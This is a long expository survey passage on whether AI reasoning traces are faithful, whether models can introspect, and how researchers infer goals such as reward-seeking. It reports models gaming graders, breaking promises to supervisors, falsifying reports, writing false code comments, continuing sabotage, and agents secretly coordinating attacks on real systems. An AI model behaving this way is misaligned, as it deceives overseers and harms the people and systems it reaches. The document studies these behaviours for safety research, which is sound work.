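They also found, more persuasively, that part of the hint's effect on the answer could pass through the trace even when the trace did not mention the hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that this might happen because a trace involves many small choices, and the hint can tip some of them while each step still looks plausible. In the drug case, the colleague's guess might lead the model to discuss the most alarming trial first and treat a reassuring one as too small. The answer would depend on those steps, but the trace would not show why the model chose them.

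### Steps that look important and steps that are

A reader of a long trace naturally looks for the step that decided the matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well the text identifies it. They measured a step's importance by rerunning the model from different points in the trace:

A = Q − V

V is the share of reruns that reach the trace's final answer when the model continues from just before the step, and Q is the share when it continues from just after. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark made no difference to the share, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the share from about 52% to 94%, so A (Q minus V) was 0.42.

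The team did this with small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using 50 reruns at every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the share by more than 10 percentage points. In the model they studied most closely, only about 2% of steps qualified.

The team then tested whether other language models could judge which steps were consequential by reading the traces. Because the reruns contained random error, even a perfect judge would not get full marks, so the team estimated the highest achievable score. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that on problems like those in the training set. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of it on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20% on traces that ended in a right one. Human readers might do better, but even after training on many labelled examples, the judges usually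 failed to find the step that led to a correct solution.

A step that mentions a hint may still not affect the answer. Du and colleagues gave one model 100 stories in which, according to most people, the author had behaved badly, and asked for its own verdict. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that affected the verdict. With a hint that the author had done nothing wrong, only 15% did. The hint seems to have largely fixed the verdict before the model began to write. In a hint experiment, a trace that mentions the hint would count as faithful even if none of its steps affected the answer.

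In the mathematics problems, too, many outcomes were predictable from the start. With its longer reasoning mode on, the smallest Qwen3 model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. This doesn't mean that such problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", as Du and colleagues say, because someone who reliably gets long divisions right still has to work through each one. The team makes a similar point about logic puzzles, where a strong model may need a step to get the answer but write it so reliably that the measure gives it no importance.

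*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models settle on answers early. According to Young, it used probes on activations and found that models often go on writing after committing to an answer. Young also cites an estimate that tokens affect the answer less and less after about 70 to 85% of a trace. A late promise to double-check may therefore change nothing. However, when the smallest Qwen3 model solved problems correctly with the longer mode off, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the steps that most often affected the answer.

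### What an unfaithful trace can still reveal

The hints in most of these experiments, such as a professor favouring answer A, are so simple that a model can use them without writing out any working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore tested what happens when the hint is hard to use. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

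METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B by pairing the clues with mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had got wrong on all ten attempts. If the model now got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR looked at 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not work out without writing out its reasoning. In only three of them did the written reasoning plausibly leave out both the clue and the steps from it to the answer.

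This result uses a loose definition of faithfulness. In METR's example, a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. In the trace, the model attributes the multiplication to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the trace contains the steps, although a reader could follow them without learning that the model had been given the answer. When METR counted traces as faithful only if the model admitted using the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. Because the models tended to ignore clues, METR used an unusual prompt to make them use the clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have led the models to mention clues more often.

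METR then tested whether a reader could tell when a model had used a clue, even if the model did not acknowledge it in the trace. For this test, METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that were easy enough for the models to understand without a trace.

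Those rates would make o3 more useful for choosing which traces a person should read than for deciding whether an answer relied on a clue. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers did. A detector this accurate would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 38 of the other 990, so only about one in five flagged answers would have relied on a clue.

This experiment measures monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect an important property of the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is whether the explanation matches what produced the output. Young cites Meek and colleagues (2025) for this distinction in both studies. In the drug case, the model might write in its trace that the researcher seems to expect a yes, then claim to decide on the evidence alone. If the wish to agree decided the answer, the trace is unfaithful, but a reader looking for flattery can still see the warning sign. In another trace,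 the model might correctly report the comparison that produced the yes but not mention that it had passed over three trials with the opposite result. Each reported step would be accurate, but the reader could not detect the selective use of evidence.

For safety work, monitorability may be enough. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hidden influence can tip a model into some harmful acts, but that complicated schemes would require planning that shows up in the trace. The researcher with the drug question needs more than monitorability, because a small nudge that the trace doesn't mention could change the model's answer from no to yes.

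### Newer models need the trace less

METR's reassuring result about difficult clues depends on the model being unable to work them out silently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at silent reasoning than its predecessors, so some clues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to work through in text may be easy enough for Mythos 5.2 to use without mentioning them. Better silent reasoning could also explain why OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but so could a change in what the model writes down or in how training shapes the text.

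Young suggests that training contributes to the gap between traces and answers. When developers reward only correct final answers, they don't directly reward a model for keeping its trace readable or for repeating in the answer what it admitted in the trace. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it example solutions, and the model's traces mixed languages and were hard to read.

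The hint experiments also offer some evidence of a trend. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used hints any more, which would have made the test useless, but the Redwood study found that every Claude model it tested still followed them. The newer ones did so less often than the older models that Chen and colleagues had tested, but the decline was not steady. Claude Fable 5, one of the newest, followed incorrect hints more often than any other Claude model. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the newer GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates in the study and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' traces, as Anthropic does for its newest models, so the full traces may have contained acknowledgements that the summaries left out.

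A trace can also misrepresent what the model is about to do. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes an Anthropic test in which models took over a task where someone had already begun to undermine a research project in small ways. The later of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it did, its outputs were also much more likely than the other two models' to differ from its written reasoning.

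## Whether models can explain themselves when asked

A reasoning trace can help produce an answer because it comes first, whereas an explanation requested afterwards comes too late to affect that answer. If the researcher gets a yes to the drug question and then asks why, the model generates new text, which may cite several large trials that found a higher risk. Information about those trials may have led to the yes, or the text may mention them only because justifications of a yes usually include such evidence.

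Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that users get only a justification of the answer, not an account of how the model produced it. To write an explanation, the model runs again and predicts likely tokens, as it did for the answer. A true account of the process would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer. If the model has no access to these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may make the two more consistent, but it doesn't solve this problem. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

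Sarkar illustrates the harm with a New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the citations by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and listed the legal databases that supposedly held them.

Sarkar still sees a use for these texts, because people often need help judging an answer more than they need to know how the model produced it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula mainly wants to know what the formula does. Sarkar suggests that a system asked to explain itself should first say that it cannot, then give arguments for and against its answer. A list of reasons to doubt the model's "yes" would help the researcher, however the model had arrived at that answer.

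The argument that models cannot explain themselves assumes that they have no access to the computation behind their answers, which is open to question. When a model explains an answer in the same conversation, its attention can draw on activations from earlier positions, including those just before the answer. Only experiments can show whether it uses them in its explanation.

### What would count as introspection

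In October 2025 Lindsey of Anthropic published such experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For a model's report about its internal state to count as introspection there, it has to meet four conditions:

- Accuracy. The report is true. A model that adds numbers one way and describes the school method fails here.
- Grounding. The state causes the report, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a language model may only be repeating its training.
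- Internality. The model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation. The model registers the state before putting it into words. If something pushes a model to say "love", it may write "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything beforehand.

Lindsey does not test the last condition directly. He also discusses a definition by Song and colleagues, which requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. This matters for the drug question because if a second model could explain the yes equally well from the conversation alone, the first model's explanation would deserve no special weight.

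### Injecting a concept

Researchers usually don't know what state a model is in, so they cannot check its reports. Lindsey got around this by creating the state.

1. Find a direction for a concept. Subtracting the average activation for other words from the activation for "bread" gives a vector v.
2. Insert it. While the model reads a question and replies, replace the activation h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
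3. Ask. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Compare with trials in which nothing was inserted.

To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought, name the concept, notice the injection before writing the word, and stay coherent. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. Injecting the same vectors did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

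Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the nine released models, but among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better. Models that had only been pretrained often raised false alarms, reporting injections that had not happened, and none of them named concepts correctly more often than it raised false alarms. Some unreleased versions trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms.

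Failures were much more common than successes. In one trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could take over the reply altogether. Even in successful trials, only the detection and the name of the concept were verifiable. The model may have made up the rest, such as a remark that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

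Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles a user asking for an explanation. Lindsey forced the model to reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often said that it had meant it when Lindsey also injected the bread vector into the activations before the word. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect, so the model's account of its intention drew on its earlier activations. This counts against Sarkar's premise. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was the injection. Similarly, a model might correctly report that it had been about to say yes but invent the reason.

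### Noticing without identifying

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives each model's highest rate at any layer, counting only replies that made sense. Qwen's two rates come from different layers.

| Model | Reports an injection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
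|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and then guess. The models may name the correct concept only because the injected vector keeps pushing them towards the word.

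The controls also show how easily an injection can distort a report. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these false claims, so some detection remains after allowing for them.

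*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. One group of features promotes the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates features in earlier layers that suppress this default. The pretrained version of the model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This kind of training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that drives Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

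*Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections in its replies while its intermediate activations showed signs of detecting them. Adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points. But the study also found that similar information lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so users can't rely on a more informative prompt to make a model's reports more accurate.

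Smaller models did worse when Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, their reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet probes detected the change in the activations of two of the models with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and a model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Size may explain why Ferrara found no ability where others found a weak one, though the studies also differed in the alterations made and the questions used.

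Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments disturb models in ways that never occur in training. Noticing a planted concept is also much simpler than explaining why a trial outweighed a lawsuit.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

The comparison with an outsider is easier to make for ordinary behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their behaviour in nine evaluations, then compared the predictions with what the models did. In one evaluation, the models predicted, for each of many academic subjects, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

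| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own did. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better predictor still, at 0.53. Asking about "you" did lower the estimates. From a description alone, models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. The strongest models showed no clear advantage, though the data could not rule out a small one.

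*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, offers evidence that models can explain themselves. It tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict the model's other behaviour, then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own reasoning trace, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write one.

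Both findings could be true, because explaining one answer is a different task from estimating how often one behaves a certain way across many situations. Similarity between models is another possible explanation. Song and colleagues, whose work Lindsey discusses, found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves. The replacement explanations all came from models in other families, so this experiment cannot distinguish self-knowledge from similarity between models in the same family.

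### Training models to describe themselves

If models do not describe themselves well by default, developers can try to teach them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) experimented on a model to obtain correct descriptions of it for training. For one task, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether and how the answer changed. They then trained models to predict the result.

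| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's answers | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% |

Trained models also learned to predict what happens when researchers swap activations between two prompts, and to describe what a feature responds to. In each task, a model learned to describe itself better than a model from another family learned to describe it. Similarity again explains at least part of this advantage. Llama-3-8B described the features of its close relative Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B described them somewhat less well.

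Training also changes the model, so its descriptions may go out of date as it learns them. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this when they trained four models on records of their own behaviour. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, too, the trained copy described the original model rather than itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tried to limit the change by minimising

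loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The second term measures how much the model's answers differ from the original's, and λ sets its weight. The model's behaviour still changed a little, so some of the training explanations were wrong for the new model. In those cases, its explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, although no training example had described that behaviour. Without the second term, the explanations matched the original model better. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the models have complete access to their own computations.

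### Checking an explanation against behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, proposed making agreement between related outputs a general aim of training. For explanations, a score φ is 0 if what the model says about its behaviour fits what it does, and −1 if it doesn't. One version of the proposal maximises

usual training objective + λ × average φ

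If 30 of 100 explanations fail, the average score is −0.3. The usual objective has to stay, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

The researcher can use the same test without training anything. Suppose the prompt contains an abstract and mentions that a colleague expects a yes. The model answers yes and gives the higher disease rate among treated patients as the decisive factor. If that explanation is right, swapping the rates in the abstract and asking again in a new conversation should change the answer to no.

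An explanation can pass this test and still leave something out, as these invented results show:

| Higher rate of illness | Colleague's remark | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | Expects a yes | Yes |
| Untreated patients | Expects a yes | No |
| Treated patients | Removed | No |

The first two rows confirm that the rates mattered. The third shows that the remark also mattered, because the model did not answer yes when given the same rates without it. The model's explanation was consistent with its behaviour but mentioned only one of two necessary factors. The test also would not show how the model used the rates. It might have compared them, or only reacted to a large number beside the word "treated".

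Pres and colleagues accept that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty". If people judge the explanations, training may reward plausible ones over true ones. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. Li and colleagues advise checking models' descriptions of themselves against more rigorous methods when much is at stake.

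More tests would catch more omissions, but ten factors that can each be present or absent already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the prompt. Each version needs several runs because the model samples its output at random. And researchers can test only the factors they have thought of, which may not include the one the model left out.

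## Inferring a model's goals

Testing an explanation against a model's behaviour can show that a colleague's remark changed the answer, but not whether the model was trying to please or took the remark as evidence. Knowing how developers trained the model doesn't settle this, because reinforcement learning scores what a model produces, not why it produces it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which developers rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed at that end.

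### Two goals with the same score

Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 questions about drugs, and an automatic grader gives one point for each answer that matches an answer key. The model might learn to tell users the truth, or it might learn to work out which answers earn points.

| Situation | Model that aims to inform the user | Model that aims to please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a correct key | 1,000 right answers, 1,000 points | 1,000 right answers, 1,000 points |
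| Training with 20 errors in the key | 1,000 right answers, 980 points | 980 right answers, 1,000 points |
| In use, on a drug with weak evidence, if the model believes graders like confidence | "Possibly, but the trials are small" | "Yes" |

If the answer key is correct, both models score 1,000, so training favours neither. If the key contains 20 errors, training favours the model that aims to please the grader, provided that model can guess where the errors are. Developers can remove this advantage by finding and correcting the errors, but the two models then score the same, so training still does nothing to remove the wrong goal.

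More varied examples would have corrected the game-playing agent, since running right earns nothing when the coin is on the left. Højmark and colleagues point out that this fix may fail here, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments will score well on the new examples too. The 1,000 answers would also fit other aims, such as agreeing with medical journals, or a large collection of habits with no overall aim.

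### Opposed beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to separate the two goals by changing what a model believes. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They used invented documents to change these beliefs, rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might not believe the prompt or might recognise the test and act accordingly.

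1. Choose a harmless difference in programming style, such as single or double quotation marks around text.
2. Write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, set in a world where the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. Write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what graders and users like, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
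4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare their style.

If R is the share of programs with double quotes, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double)

Rates of 90% and 20% would give a gap of 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The team mostly reported the gap in log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move:

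ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 3.6

The documents need to describe parties with opposed preferences. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models inferred what the other parties wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

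The researchers tested the method on three models, one each trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually pointed to the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

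They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. If the later versions had just learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

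The most worrying result concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
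| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model mostly honest, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. In one reasoning trace, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats broken commitments as failures, worked out that a grader running software tests would fail an honest refusal, and then broke its promise. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, produced similar results.

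Redwood Research had trained two open models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests, and this training also made them more reward-seeking. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These are among the best experiments on a model's goals, because they change the suspected cause and measure the effect. But the trend during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another aim, for instance by avoiding retraining.

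In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked well. Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

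### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggested the same.

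Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks, divided equally among 10 kinds. A habit that suits only one kind can be rewarded, and so strengthened, up to 1,000 times. If there are 1,000 kinds instead, that number falls to 10. A habit of trying to work out what the grader will reward can be strengthened up to 10,000 times in either case.

Reward may still be the wrong goal to look for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible as wanting high reward on the current task, and carry different risks.

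### Reading motives from activations

Some reasoning about graders never appears in a model's text. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.8 that used a monitor of the model's activations. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. The Jacobian lens can list words associated with such a thought, and natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic released in May 2026, describe it in sentences.

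Anthropic calls the copy of the model that describes an activation h the verbalizer, and the copy that rebuilds it as ĥ the reconstructor. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between h and ĥ:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured success as

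variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations give 0.15, the result is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true, or even readable.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one case, a user told the model to calculate a sum with a software tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, which could look like deliberate deception. But the descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed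 the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing supported part of this account by showing that the model drew more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker, often before the prompt gave any plausible sign of this. That led the researchers to the cause: faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

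Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told during training not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used them anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. In the audit of the model, the descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. They found awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model's text never mentioned a test.

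Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, 26% for SWE-bench Verified (a standard programming benchmark), and below 1% for ordinary conversations.

Since nobody can observe the model's beliefs, the researchers tested whether the readings moved in the expected direction. Steering the model's activations towards evaluation awareness raised the readings, and steering away lowered them. More realistic versions of the test questions produced equal or lower readings.

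The readings are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test. The rule that one description out of 50 is enough to count as suspicion is arbitrary. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, this rule detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the sampled tokens missed the sentences where the model mentioned its suspicion.

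### A hidden objective with a known answer

To test whether auditors can discover a model's goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Anthropic built one in 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how four human teams investigated it and have released a replica for others to study.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers in training. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and a more harmful one was giving lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. An auditor had to discover the motive behind all the odd behaviour, which was to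 exploit what the model took to be known errors in its scoring.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

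That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five times in six to find a planted goal linked to dozens of visible quirks. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often included particular biases, but not the idea that connected them. A goal that arose by accident could be harder to find, and nobody would have a known answer to check the auditor's against.

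### False details in the descriptions

To learn which parts of a description to trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations made about the source text. The descriptions were right about general themes more often than about names or quotations. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from a description usually made the rebuilt activation less accurate than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

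False claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind may not help. These checks work only for statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. If a description of the drug answer said that the model wanted the researcher's approval, there would be no passage to check it against. The verbalizer, itself a language model, might have inferred a plausible motive that the activation did not contain. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

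### What investigators concluded about real incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and investigators had to infer motives that nobody had planted in the agents. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" in September. Painter (2026) stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed. Painter is president of METR, which had investigated the largest case, an attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

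METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This narrows the possible motives, but an agent might want to know the scoring rules to get a high mark by any means, or to find out what the task required. As in the example with the answer key, the two aims lead to the same behaviour until the score and the developers' wishes conflict.

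Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Recklessness in an assigned task is a different fault from a secret goal and would need a different remedy.

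The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reran an incident under changed conditions. According to the institute, Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project and its maintainer during a July test, without causing harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

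Ignorance of the harm is therefore an unlikely explanation. The model may have known about the harm and given it little weight, or it may have disbelieved the statement that the target was real. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting beliefs in the prompt because a model may not accept them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint could come from better aims or from better recognition of tests.

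### Goals, roles and inconsistency

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the agents in the incidents almost as a society whose members debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) notes that others see only careless testing and poor network security. Careless testing explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them.

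Role-play is one explanation that does not involve lasting goals. Models learn from text that includes stories about hackers, so an agent told it is taking part in a simulated attack may play the attacker and treat a statement that the target is real as part of the story. This fits both the Anthropic incidents and the institute's reruns. It would also explain how a model can condemn an attack in one conversation and carry it out in another, since the two prompts would lead it to play different roles.

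Models can also be inconsistent in ways that serve no aim. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes repeatedly answered 48 to a problem while its own calculations kept producing 24. Anthropic's researchers suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers. Apparent reward-seeking can also be fragile. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number after a line of code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers more often. But the original behaviour changed with the size of the reward and other small details of the prompt, and it did not appear in the public version of the service.

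Inconsistency alone does not explain the o3 results well, because random variation would have affected every pair of parties, and the growth was concentrated in the pairs that included the grader. Role-play is harder to rule out, because training might have taught o3 to act like a model being tested. If a model plays that role in nearly every situation, the role meets the definition of a goal, since it tends towards the same outcome across varied circumstances. If the cues for the role disappear, a model that is only playing it should stop, while a model with a lasting goal should look for other ways to reach it.

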